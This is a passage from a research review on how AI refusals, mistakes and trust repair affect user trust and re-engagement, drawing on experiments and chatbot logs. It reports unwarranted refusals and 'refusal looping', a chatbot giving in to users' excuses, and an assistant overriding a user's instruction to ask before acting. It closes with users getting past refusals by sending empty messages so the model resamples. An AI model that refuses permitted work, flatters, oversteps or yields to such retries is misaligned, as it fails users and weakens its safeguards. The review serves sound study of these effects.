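The moving threshold has a problem of its own. It follows this rule:

threshold = 0.5 + c × (1 − trust) + m × (1 − mood)

The weights c and m depend on the persona. Kuzmenko and Shvai write that low trust raises the threshold and makes refusal more likely. But under their rule-based policies, the robot refuses when the estimated risk is above the threshold, so a higher threshold means fewer refusals. If c is 0.2, m is 0.1 and mood is 0.5, the threshold is 0.57 when trust is 0.9 and 0.69 when trust is 0.3. The robot would then refuse a command with an estimated risk of 0.6 from the more trusting person but carry it out for the less trusting one.

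Either direction is defensible. A robot might give way to a distrustful person to win them back, or be more careful with them because it can't risk another accident. But the choice also affects the scores, because the Gym compares the true risk with the same threshold to decide whether a refusal was justified. Refusing the same command can count as correct at one level of trust and as a mistake at another. The Gym's F1 is therefore not comparable with the F1 of a chatbot safety test, where the correct answer stays fixed.

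The horizon is shorter than some of the paper's wording suggests. Trust carries over from one command to the next within an episode. Kuzmenko and Shvai write about sustaining trust over repeated episodes, but they evaluate the policies on independent episodes and describe no carry-over between them. An episode must contain more than 30 commands on average, since masked PPO refused 31.2 under stress. This is closer to one long session with a robot than to a month of living with one.

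The simulated person also keeps giving commands however low trust falls, unlike the carer, who stopped asking about medicines. To model longer periods, the simulation would have to carry trust over from one episode to the next, let the person withhold commands, and count the useful tasks that the person never asked the robot to do. These changes to the software would be small, but choosing realistic values for them would require data collected from people over weeks.

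### Language models in the part of the user

A language model can play a user who argues, makes excuses and changes the subject, which the Gym's equations can't do. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one to test chatbots on people who are angry or excusing bad behaviour. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a persona from each of 298 written dialogues, on subjects ranging from theft to harmless chat. Each persona covered the person's situation, emotional vocabulary, habits, attitude to the chatbot, sense of responsibility and likely goal. The simulator then played each persona in six-turn conversations with five chatbots, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o, all of which are now several generations old.

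Each persona talked to each chatbot twice, producing 2,980 conversations. The simulator worked from the persona alone the first time, and the other time it also followed a script in which emotion rose from mild confusion through blame and a direct challenge to weary defiance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, labelled the breakdowns in each conversation, including contradictory moral advice, shallow sympathy and "refusal looping", in which the chatbot repeats a rigid refusal without responding to what the person has said. Three people reviewed 100 of the labelled conversations, and the majority approved 92% of the labels, although agreement among the reviewers was modest after allowing for chance.

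The emotional script raised the share of GPT-4o's conversations with at least one breakdown from 64% to 77%. Pressure from an angry user seems to have made GPT-4o less consistent. It gave contradictory advice in 22% of conversations, up from 13%, and went along with the user's excuses in 17%, up from 9%. Refusal looping did not contribute to the increase. It occurred in 10% of GPT-4o's conversations with or without the script, and became less common in the other four chatbots.

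Deng and colleagues argue that refusals repeated word for word lead to a dead end, where the user escalates or stops talking. Their simulation can't test this claim, because the script required the simulated users to escalate and didn't let them leave before the sixth turn. In one conversation, a man who is threatening his girlfriend says in the fifth turn that he is done talking, then sends another message. The researchers say they built the simulator to stress-test chatbots, not to reproduce real users in full.

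### How closely simulated users match real ones

Allowing a simulated user to leave would help only if it left when a person would. The most direct evidence on whether it does comes from sales. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, analysed 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the real conversation up to a certain point, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the customer's real one. Another model judged how close the writer of each message was to buying.

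The simulator did well on customers who eventually paid. For those who didn't, the simulated customers expressed resistance in 13.5% of messages, compared with 25.1% for the real ones. They also appeared to be considering the purchase in 40.1% of messages, compared with 21.9% for the real ones. When one real customer answered "Busy", the simulated customer asked about the price.

To correct this, Chen told the simulator that it could be bored, curt or impatient. On average, the simulated customers then seemed about as interested as the real ones. But the simulator had become more resistant with every customer, so it now made the eventual buyers too reluctant. The difference between its errors for the two groups hardly changed, from 0.304 to 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 4. A study of refusals could go wrong in the same way. Its simulator might correctly predict how many users leave after a refusal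 but be wrong about which ones. For example, it might show a curious student leaving, when the user who would really leave is a nurse whose work questions keep getting blocked.

Chen's figures may understate the problem, because every comparison used a point at which the real customer had replied, which leaves out customers who went silent. But resisting a sales pitch differs from wanting an answer and not getting one, and people who need an answer may be more persistent than people who never wanted to buy.

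Simulated users are also too easy to please in customer service. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, all served by the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. It wrote almost no short messages, while 29% of people's messages were short. People were more willing to blame the agent, while the simulated customers tended to politely try another approach.

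Zhou and colleagues combined several such measures into an index of resemblance from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. In a small trial, a prompt based on the study's findings made GPT-5 mini more humanlike in some respects but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users.

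Their results on ratings matter more for refusals. After each conversation, participants said whether they would use the agent again, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. It overestimated their willingness by 0.83 points on a scale with at most five options. A developer who used such ratings to predict whether people would return after a refusal would probably be too optimistic. The tasks' automatic score doesn't solve this, because it checks only whether the customer database ended up in the expected state. It can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal, and people considered 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes.

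Language models are no better at imitating people's reliance on AI. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared open models with the published results of an experiment in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to use the answer or look the question up themselves. When the AI sounded confident about college mathematics, people relied on it 90% of the time. One small model relied on it 5% of the time and another 95%. When the AI sounded unsure, people relied on it 15% of the time, but the second model still did so 83% of the time.

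Larger models did better in a separate test that measured the probability of each choice, but the best was still wrong by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It also predicted the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, less accurately than a rule that assumed no differences. Wang and Hu conclude that these models can't replace measurements of human reliance. None of the models was a leading commercial one. A stronger model might do better, but it would need to pass the same test before it could replace those measurements.

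Some results are more encouraging. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective and cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants over several turns. In *ToolTurns* (2026), simulated users' messages came close to human ones on clarity and awareness of context, although they were wordier and more cooperative. These findings are compatible with the negative ones, because a simulator can write sensible messages and help show which of two assistants is better without being able to predict when a person will give up.

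Simulated users are therefore most useful for questions about the chatbot, such as whether it refuses consistently, repeats itself or gives in to pressure. For questions about people, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the systems still rank in the same order. In a study of refusals, those tasks should include harmless requests that the system refuses, and participants should be free to stop using the system.

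## Experiments with repeated refusals and repeated failures

Equations and language models can't yet replace human participants in studies of repeated refusals, so some researchers have studied people directly. The largest such experiment varied how often a system refused within one session but randomized the order of refusals. Evidence on the effect of order comes from experiments in which machines make repeated mistakes. Applying it to refusals requires care, because a refusal may be a deliberate choice rather than a mistake.

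### Eighteen questions and up to four refusals

Nahar and colleagues recruited 599 adults in the United States, nearly three quarters of whom used AI tools at least a few times a week. Each participant saw 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. After each question, they clicked a button and a response appeared as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had prepared the responses beforehand with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every question had a true answer, a false answer and a refusal, so differences between questions couldn't explain the results.

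Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. The table shows what each of the five groups saw and how satisfied they were with the refusals.

| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals | Satisfaction with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 9 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Two, unexplained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Two, explained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Four, unexplained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 |
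| Four, explained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when refusals were rare and by 0.18 when they were frequent, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. Without a reason, people disliked two refusals as much as four, but both ratings were near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall.

The experiment doesn't show why reasons helped less when refusals were frequent. People may stop accepting excuses from a system that often fails to answer. The reasons may also have become repetitive. The system gave only two, insufficient information and conflicting information, so people who got four refusals read each one twice. A reason that seems informative the first time may look like a stock phrase the second time. If repetition is the cause, reasons specific to each question might keep their value.

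Participants could partly tell false answers from true ones, rating the false ones 0.82 points less accurate, but they still preferred false answers to refusals. On average, they rated their satisfaction 1.94 points higher for answers than for refusals, but only 0.75 points higher for true answers than for false ones.

This dissatisfaction doesn't seem to have spread to the other 16 responses. Average satisfaction over all 18 responses was 3.38 in the group with no refusals and 3.21 in the group with two explained ones. Replacing two average answers (3.38) with two explained refusals (1.91) would lower the average by 0.16, nearly all of the 0.17 difference.

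At the end, participants rated the whole system on qualities such as friendliness, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it in future. These ratings didn't differ significantly between the five groups overall, but they did among people with a high need for cognitive closure, who want definite answers and dislike ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured this need with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." People one standard deviation above the average on this measure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did.

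The same people were worse at recognising false answers. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people one standard deviation below the average. So the people who liked refusing systems least had the most to gain from a system that withholds doubtful answers. A setting that turned off such refusals would probably appeal most to the people least able to spot the resulting mistakes.

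### How far the overall ratings can be taken

The overall ratings make it unlikely that refusals do large, immediate harm to a system's reputation, at least for knowledge-based refusals at these rates. Judging by the group sizes and the spread of scores, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.3 points between no refusals and four. It could have missed a smaller effect, which could still matter if it built up over months.

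The ratings also suggest how people count a refusal, which the Beta model doesn't specify. Suppose trust starts at 0.50, with a = b = 1, and each experience has a weight of 1. Nine true answers and nine false ones leave trust at 0.50. Seven of each plus four refusals also leave it at 0.50 if refusals count for nothing, but lower it to 0.40 if each counts as a failure. On a scale from 1 to 5, that difference would be about 0.4 points, which is large enough for the experiment to detect. People therefore probably didn't count "I am unable to answer" as a full failure. This inference is rough because the overall rating combined trust with warmth and usefulness.

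Nahar and colleagues also tested whether refusals make a system's other answers more credible. Participants rated the answers as equally accurate in all five groups, so they didn't infer that a system willing to admit ignorance must be fairly sure when it does answer. The researchers conclude that users don't automatically recognise caution as discernment.

In this experiment, however, the refusing systems showed no discernment, because the researchers replaced equal numbers of true and false answers with refusals. Half of the answers given were false in every group, so participants were right to give the refusing systems no extra credit. A real system that declines when it is unsure should be more accurate when it answers, and its users might notice this over time. To test this, researchers would have to replace mostly false answers with refusals and let participants learn which answers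 were wrong.

The participants' situation also differed from ordinary use. The median session lasted under 17 minutes. The researchers chose the questions, so a refusal didn't deprive participants of anything they needed, and they couldn't reword a question or go elsewhere. No refusal described a request as dangerous. Nahar and colleagues say the random order prevented them from examining whether a refusal changed how people rated the next answer.

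One exploratory result concerns acceptability more than trust. After the session, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I find it frustrating when AI systems refuse to answer." Those who had seen reasons viewed refusals in general less negatively, so giving reasons may make refusing more acceptable. However, they didn't rate the system itself any higher.

### Mistakes, apologies and promises

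Research on robots has examined repeated failures in more depth. Work on trust repair studies what a machine can say or do to win back trust after a failure. An unwarranted refusal is a failure from the user's point of view, so the results may also apply to what a chatbot should say when it declines a request.

In Esterwood and Robert's *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), 100 people worked with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot brought ten boxes, one at a time, and the person checked each serial number. The third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong. After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied the mistake, explained it, promised to do better or stayed silent, depending on the group. Participants reported their trust before and after each mistake.

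When the robot stayed silent, each mistake lowered trust by about a point relative to a robot that made none (1.08, 0.93 and 1.00 points). People didn't seem to get used to the mistakes, even though they could reject a wrong box without losing any score. The Beta model predicts that later mistakes matter less: starting from a = b = 1 with equal weights, the predicted drop is 0.15 for the first mistake and less than half that, 0.06, for the third. The experiment is too small to rule out such a decline, since the true third drop could plausibly be between 0.37 and 1.63 points.

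No repair strategy had a significant overall effect after any of the three mistakes. Promises limited the loss of trust among people who liked the idea of working with robots, but only after the second mistake. Esterwood and Robert suggest that people are still forming their view of the robot at the first mistake and revising it at the third. Each group had only 20 people, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

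The robot's explanation, "I see, that was the wrong serial number," was also weak because it confirmed the mistake without giving its cause. Other studies of trust repair have had mixed results. Of the seven studies of apologies that Esterwood and Robert reviewed, three found that apologies restored trust, three found no effect, and one found that they made matters worse.

*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) describes a later, larger experiment with 240 people. None of the four strategies fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three mistakes, according to *Robot*, a University of Michigan news article about the study. Robert warned in the article that people may start to work around such a robot and perform worse as a result.

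These strategies don't all suit refusals. A chatbot that follows a fixed policy will refuse the same request tomorrow, so a promise to do better would be false. An apology stays truthful but may sound hollow by the tenth identical refusal. An explanation can be true every time and can help the person decide where else to ask. But if a policy refuses requests it should accept, changing the policy is the better way to repair trust.

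### Early and late failures

Refusals can come early or late in a person's use of a chatbot. A chatbot might refuse often while it has little information about a new user and less often later, or a stricter update might surprise people who have used it happily for months. Two experiments varied when mistakes happened, and in both, late mistakes did more damage than early ones.

In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) had 257 people complete three banking or insurance tasks with a prototype chatbot. The conversation broke down on the first, second or third task, or on none. A breakdown typically occurs when a chatbot misinterprets a request or fails to recognise one that it could have handled. To the customer, an unrecognised request is much like a knowledge-based refusal, because in both cases they don't get help.

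The researchers measured trust in the chatbot for each task and overall. After a breakdown, trust for a task and people's emotional state both recovered if the next task went well. Overall trust was lower the more recently the breakdown had occurred. Whether the tasks were critical or minor did not affect either result at the end.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) studied false positives, which resemble unwarranted harm-based refusals because the system treats something harmless as dangerous. Their 364 participants played military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each watched a classifier judge 14 images. The classifier either made no mistakes or made one, on the first image, the last image or a random one. A separate group of 117 people had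 rated how severe each possible mistake was.

Timing mattered mainly when the mistake was severe. Trust averaged 2.72 out of 5 after a severe mistake on the last image, and 3.35 after a minor one in the same position. Across both kinds of mistake, average trust was only slightly lower when the mistake came at the end than when it came at the beginning (3.01 against 3.11). One participant who saw an early mistake in the social media setting said they first thought the classifier was bad, then came to think it was surprisingly good.

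Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe mistakes do the most harm when the stakes are high. Compared with no mistakes, such a mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting, a statistically significant drop, and by 0.55 points in the social media setting, which was not significant. But each group had only about 23 people, too few to show that the two drops differ, and the setting had no significant effect of its own in the main analysis. The result is therefore compatible with Følstad and colleagues' finding that critical tasks made no difference.

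Late failures may have done more damage for at least two reasons. People may give more weight to recent events (recency bias), or a success after a failure may repair trust, which can't happen when the failure is on the last task. Neither experiment can separate these explanations, because the people with the most recent failure also had no success after it. Asking everyone again a day later would help. If recency is the cause, the difference between early and late failures should shrink when both are about a day old.

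The order effect might reverse in ordinary use. Participants in these experiments continued after an early failure because the study gave them more tasks, and later successes could restore their trust. Ordinary users can leave before that happens, as the carer did with medicines, so early refusals may do more harm outside the laboratory, even if people who stay forgive them more easily.

A company that asks users about trust just after a successful answer will probably get higher scores than one that asks just after a refusal, even if their policies are identical. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could make a system seem more reliable than it is by arranging its outputs to end on a success. A chatbot's developer can't control which request a user makes last, but can choose when to ask for a rating. Asking at fixed times, such as every Friday, would remove that choice.

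### Errors and choices

The machines in these experiments all failed by accident. A knowledge-based refusal resembles an accident, but a harm-based refusal is a choice, because the system could have answered. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people forgive a harmful choice as readily as a harmful error.

Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, carried out two simulated military missions. A partner, either a robot or a human soldier, led each student through an area with hidden explosives. The partner first avoided an explosive. Later, one went off a few metres ahead, suddenly but harmlessly. On one mission, the partner then said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. The order of the two explanations varied.

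Students rated the partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity (whether it was honest and principled). The table shows the average ratings at three points in each mission.

| Explanation and aspect | After the early success | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
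| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner blamed its sensor, its perceived benevolence and integrity returned almost to their original levels, and its perceived ability partly recovered. After it said it had made a choice, perceived ability also partly recovered, but integrity barely changed and benevolence fell further. An honest explanation can therefore reduce trust by revealing that the partner put something else ahead of the person's safety. Kox and colleagues point out that this loss of trust may be appropriate, because the person now better understands the partner's priorities.

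Students also liked the partner less when it had made a choice. They were somewhat less willing to take it on another mission, but that difference wasn't significant. The robot and the human soldier got similar ratings throughout, although with 22 students in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The two explanations also differed in more than intent. The partner admitted having failed only when it blamed the sensor, and that admission may have sounded like an apology.

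If this pattern carries over to chatbots, Nahar and colleagues' results may be too optimistic for harm-based refusals. When their system gave a reason, it cited missing or conflicting information, which is closer to the explanation students forgave. Their combined rating might also hide a loss of perceived goodwill.

The pattern might not hold for harm-based refusals, because they are supposed to prevent danger, while the partner's choice exposed the student to it. In the survey behind the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, people trusted a robot far more when it refused a dangerous order than when it obeyed. So people accept some choices a machine makes against their wishes, and may mainly object when they think the choice serves somebody else. The carer might accept a refusal that protects her father, but resent the same refusal if she thinks it protects the company from a lawsuit.

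An experiment could test this by repeating the same refusal with different stated reasons: to protect the user, to protect another person or to comply with company policy. If people forgive inability more easily, developers might be tempted to write "I can't" when they mean "I won't." That would mislead users about the policy. Someone who believes a chatbot lacks the information may try again after the next update, or decide that it knows little about medicine in general.

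### A week of use in a few minutes

Researchers can study longer periods without running a long experiment by showing people a log of somebody else's week. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, a study of assistants that start work before anyone asks. Their 30 participants, all students or professionals familiar with language models, read four simulated logs covering study sessions, grocery shopping, deliveries and preparations for a workshop. Participants imagined being the user and rated their trust in the assistant from 1 to 5 as of days 2, 4 and 7.

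In each log, the user had told the assistant either to ask before acting or to go ahead without asking. The assistant didn't always follow this instruction, but it always did the task correctly, so any loss of trust comes from how it behaved and not from the quality of its work. In one log, a language student wants to approve every review session before it goes into the calendar. The assistant asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking, at a time when the student is free.

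Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the assistant stopped following the instruction, and rose by 1.27 points when it started following it again. When the assistant followed the instruction, ignored it and then followed it again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the assistant's final action as highly appropriate (4.71).

This result differs from the quick recovery in Følstad and colleagues' experiment, where a successful task restored trust for that task. This may be partly because Følstad and colleagues' chatbot failed to understand a request, whereas Oh and colleagues' assistant disregarded an explicit instruction, which looks more like a choice. Another possible reason is that participants in the log study rated their trust in the assistant as a whole, and overall trust was also slower to recover in the chatbot experiment.

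The closest equivalent to a refusal in these logs is an assistant that keeps asking for approval after the user has told it to go ahead, because it holds back from something it could have done. In separate comparisons, Oh and colleagues asked people to choose between an assistant that followed the user's instruction about approval but made small omissions and one that ignored the instruction but did the work perfectly. People chose the first 68.3% of the time when the user wanted to approve everything, but only 15.0% of the time when the user had delegated the task. In the delegated case, they usually preferred the assistant that did better work, even though it asked for approval needlessly.

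People were thus more tolerant of an assistant that did too little than of one that did too much. This is mildly encouraging for cautious refusal policies, but an unwarranted refusal can leave the user without an answer, which is worse than losing a few seconds to a needless question.

Oh and colleagues also had language models rate trust in assistants from simulated histories. The ratings rose with the quality of the work (a correlation of 0.70). But the models still gave fairly high ratings to assistants that often misjudged whether to act or ask, while human participants lost trust after a single such misjudgement. A study that measures trust from logs therefore still needs people to read them.

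With simulated logs, researchers can place a refusal on Monday or Saturday, keep everything else the same and compare the two. Nahar and colleagues used a random order, which didn't provide this comparison, and waiting for the same sequence to occur in ordinary use could take months. Simulated logs would suit a first comparison of refusal policies, such as one that refuses a whole subject consistently and one that refuses the same number of requests unpredictably.

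But reading about a week omits much of the experience of living through it. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study completed 14 scenarios in about 40 to 60 minutes, so each simulated week took a few minutes. They could see the whole history at each rating, and a sample page from the study includes a reminder of their previous score. Real users forget some incidents and exaggerate others. They also have many uneventful exchanges between incidents, which may reduce the effect of a bad experience. Showing participants mostly incidents, with the earlier ones still visible, probably makes trust look more changeable than it is.

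Readers also judge interactions they aren't part of. They preferred the assistant that followed the user's instruction in 85.7% of comparisons when they would have given the same instruction themselves, and in 90.6% when they wouldn't. This is good evidence that they took the user's side, as the study asked, but it also suggests that they were partly judging the assistant by a written rule. Someone whose own request has just been refused may have no rule to consult and may simply be annoyed.

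Compressing time also removes the user's choices. The next request in a log comes even if a real person would have reworded the last one, tried a rival AI or given up on the subject. Over a real month, these choices determine how many more refusals a person gets and whether any good answers follow them. A reader can report on day 7 that trust has fallen to 2 out of 5, but this can't change what the user does because the log is already written.

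Researchers could check how much these differences matter by collecting real logs from people who rate their trust during the week. Other people would then read the same logs and rate their own trust as of the same days. If the two sets of ratings rose and fell together, researchers could use log studies to compare policies with more confidence. If readers reacted more strongly than the people who lived through the week, researchers could use the gap to estimate how much to discount results such as the 1.86-point fall.

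## What logs of deployed chatbots show

Unlike simulated logs, logs of real use record what people chose to do after a refusal. They also cover far more people than an experiment could recruit. But the refusals were not assigned at random, so people who met a refusal may already have differed from people who got an answer.

### Why the obvious comparison misleads

Suppose a log contains 2,000 conversations, half of which open with a provocative request and half with an ordinary one. The chatbot refuses 800 of the provocative requests and 100 of the ordinary ones. Many people who send provocative requests only want to see what the chatbot does, so 20% of them send a second message, compared with 50% of the people who send ordinary requests. These rates are the same whether or not the chatbot refuses.

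In this example, 210 of the 900 people who received a refusal send another message (23.3%), compared with 490 of the 1,100 who received an answer (44.5%). The refusals have no effect on re-engagement. The 21-percentage-point gap comes entirely from the kind of person who tends to receive a refusal, a problem statisticians call confounding.

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) analyzes logs of 15 language models. With Koala-13b, a small open model, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Adjusting for what they had asked reduced the gap to 3 points, which could be due to chance. The adjustment changed the figures for the early GPT-4 models much less. For GPT-4o mini, it may have reversed the direction, from people being 2 points more likely to continue after a refusal to about 5 points less likely, though the latter figure could also be due to chance.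 An operator therefore can't apply a standard correction to the raw gap.

### Refusals that depend on chance

RAW stands for "Refusal Aversion in the Wild", and refusal aversion is the tendency to disengage after a refusal. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. The method relies on this variation. In one log, ten conversations open with an identical request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotizes her cousin. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and answered once. If only chance decided which user got the answer, these conversations form a small natural experiment on the effect of refusal.

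A developer could run a deliberate experiment instead, but would have to answer some requests against its own policy, which is hard to justify when the requests are dangerous. Companies that build products on another company's model can't adjust the model's refusals. RAW needs only the logs, and labelling the replies costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

Chance decides only some refusals. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeatedly gave several models the same prompts. At a common setting for randomness, between 12% and 24% of prompts drew both refusals and answers, depending on the model, and the models consistently refused most of the rest. RAW is therefore most informative about borderline requests. This limitation is less serious because those are also the requests on which a developer has a real choice.

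Kireyev used two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, both from free websites that researchers ran. The analysis includes only conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 for risk on OpenAI's moderation tool, a low threshold that excludes plainly harmless requests. Kireyev used a language model to classify whether the first reply was a refusal, then measured whether users re-engaged after it.

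### Matching and adjustment

The simplest way to use the natural experiment is to pair each refused prompt with a nearly identical one that the same model answered. Software converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. Kireyev pairs prompts with close embeddings and risk scores, then compares how often people continued the conversation after a refusal and after an answer. In one pair, two people asked Vicuna-13b for the same violent speech by a gangster. The model refused one of them, who left, and wrote the speech for the other, who continued the conversation.

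Matching prompts on the risk score alone works badly. For example, it paired a request for code to destroy the world with an exam question about a facial nerve. But strict matching discards most of the data, because many prompts have no close match with the opposite outcome. It left only 330 pairs for the March 2023 release of GPT-4.

Kireyev's main estimate therefore uses every conversation. It starts with a statistical model that predicts, from the prompt, how likely a person is to continue after an answer. Suppose 20% of the people who were refused continued, and the model predicts that 30% of them would have continued after an answer. The first estimate of the effect is then a loss of 10 percentage points.

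That prediction could be wrong, so the method tests it on people who did get answers. It gives more weight to prompts that the chatbot usually refuses, because they resemble the refused ones. An answered prompt of a kind that the chatbot refuses 75% of the time counts three times as much as one that it refuses half the time. Suppose the model predicts that 30% of this weighted group would continue, but only 26% did. The prediction was 4 points too high, and the method corrects for that:

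effect = (20% − 30%) − (26% − 30%) = −6 points

Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because, with enough data, it is accurate if either the predictions or the weights are right. If the predictions are right, the second bracket averages zero whatever the weights are. If the predictions are wrong but the weights are right, the second bracket cancels the error in the predictions.

Neither helps if the data leave out a factor that affects both refusals and whether people leave. For example, people who write in a certain style might be more likely both to provoke a refusal and to leave. Kireyev calculates how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result away, and expresses that strength as a number, Γ (gamma). If the chatbot refused one of two matched prompts and chance alone decided which, each had a 50% chance of being refused. At Γ = 3, the hidden factor could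 raise that chance to 75% for one of them, or odds of three to one. A result that would survive a factor of that strength is fairly secure.

### Thirteen estimates

Four of the 15 models appear in two pools of conversations, which makes 19 combinations of model and pool. Thirteen of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In the table, "general" means an ordinary sample of WildChat traffic, and "risky" means a sample chosen to include more risky requests. The analysis excludes harmless requests from both. A negative number is a drop in re-engagement, in percentage points.

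| Model | Pool | Effect of a refusal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
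| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

The first seven rows show a clear loss of about 3 to 17 points, and the other six show no clear effect. Kireyev's figures for the November 2023 release imply that about 14% of people continued after a refusal, when just over 27% would have continued after an answer, so the 13-point loss roughly halved re-engagement.

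The same calculation weakens two of the results that show no effect. Only 1% or 2% of people in the GPT-4.1 mini pool, and about 3% in the general pool for GPT-4o mini, would have sent a second message if they had received an answer. Refusals could hardly lower those rates, so these results don't show that users didn't mind being refused.

Six of the 13 estimates pass the Γ = 3 test. The estimates for the March 2023 and November 2023 releases of GPT-4, and for GPT-4o on general traffic, pass when the matching uses the content of the prompts. Those for GPT-4o mini on general traffic, Koala and Vicuna-33b pass only under a weaker matching that uses the risk score alone, which Kireyev says is biased towards larger losses. All six except Koala and GPT-4o mini are among the seven estimates that show clear losses.

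The November estimate is the best supported. It is based on 36,410 conversations, and when Kireyev compared only prompts that were almost word for word the same, the loss was 11.7 points, close to the main estimate of 13.4. For the January 2024 release, the main estimate is a loss of 9.8 points, but the same restriction gives a loss of 3.3, which could be due to chance. The two January figures needn't agree because they cover different prompts. But the natural experiment is most reliable for identical prompts, so the 9.8-point estimate depends more on the statistical adjustment.

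The definition of a refusal also affects the weaker results. Kireyev repeated the analysis with a second model as the judge. The three GPT-4 releases still showed clear losses of 7 to 14 points, but the loss for Vicuna-13b shrank from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer clear. The judges disagreed most about GPT-4o mini on general traffic, where the second judge counted 82% of the first judge's refusals as answers. Kireyev suspects that this model often gives soft refusals, which safety testers also find hard to score.

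### Three GPT-4 releases and two groups of users

The loss per refusal fell from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points over the three GPT-4 releases. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the decline may be chance, and the people using the site in early 2024 weren't necessarily like those using it in spring 2023. The decline therefore doesn't show that OpenAI learned to refuse more gracefully or that people got used to refusals.

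The total loss from a refusal policy depends on how often the chatbot refuses and on the loss per refusal. The March 2023 release refused about 4% of the conversations in its pool, the November release 16% and the January release 9%. Multiplying each rate by the loss per refusal gives 0.7, 2.2 and 0.9 lost continuations per 100 conversations. By this measure, the November policy led to the most lost continuations, about three times as many as the March policy, although it seems to have led to fewer per refusal.

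The same version of GPT-4o appears twice in the table, both times on the same website. A refusal lowered re-engagement by 7.6 percentage points in the general pool and 2.9 in the risky one. Kireyev concludes that the effect depends partly on the users, so nobody should read the table as a ranking of models. That advice is sound even though the difference between these two estimates could be due to chance. Part of the gap also reflects how many people would have continued after an answer, which was about 18% in the general pool and 10% in the risky one. Relative to those rates, refusals reduced re-engagement by 42% and 29%, a much smaller proportional difference than between 7.6 and 2.9 points.

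The wording of a refusal may matter too. For the November release, the estimated drop was 16.6 points after short refusals and 9.6 points after long ones. Longer refusals also did better in the Arena votes. But refusal length wasn't randomly assigned, and the two estimates are imprecise, so the results only weakly suggest that explanations keep people talking.

### People who push past a refusal

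The one large positive estimate, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, seems to reflect people staying to retry the requests it had refused. Kireyev used a language model to classify the messages they sent after a refusal. Of these, 41% were empty, and 78% of the rest repeated the refused request or tried to get round the refusal. Sending an empty message makes the chatbot try again, and in a spot check it often then produced what it had just refused.

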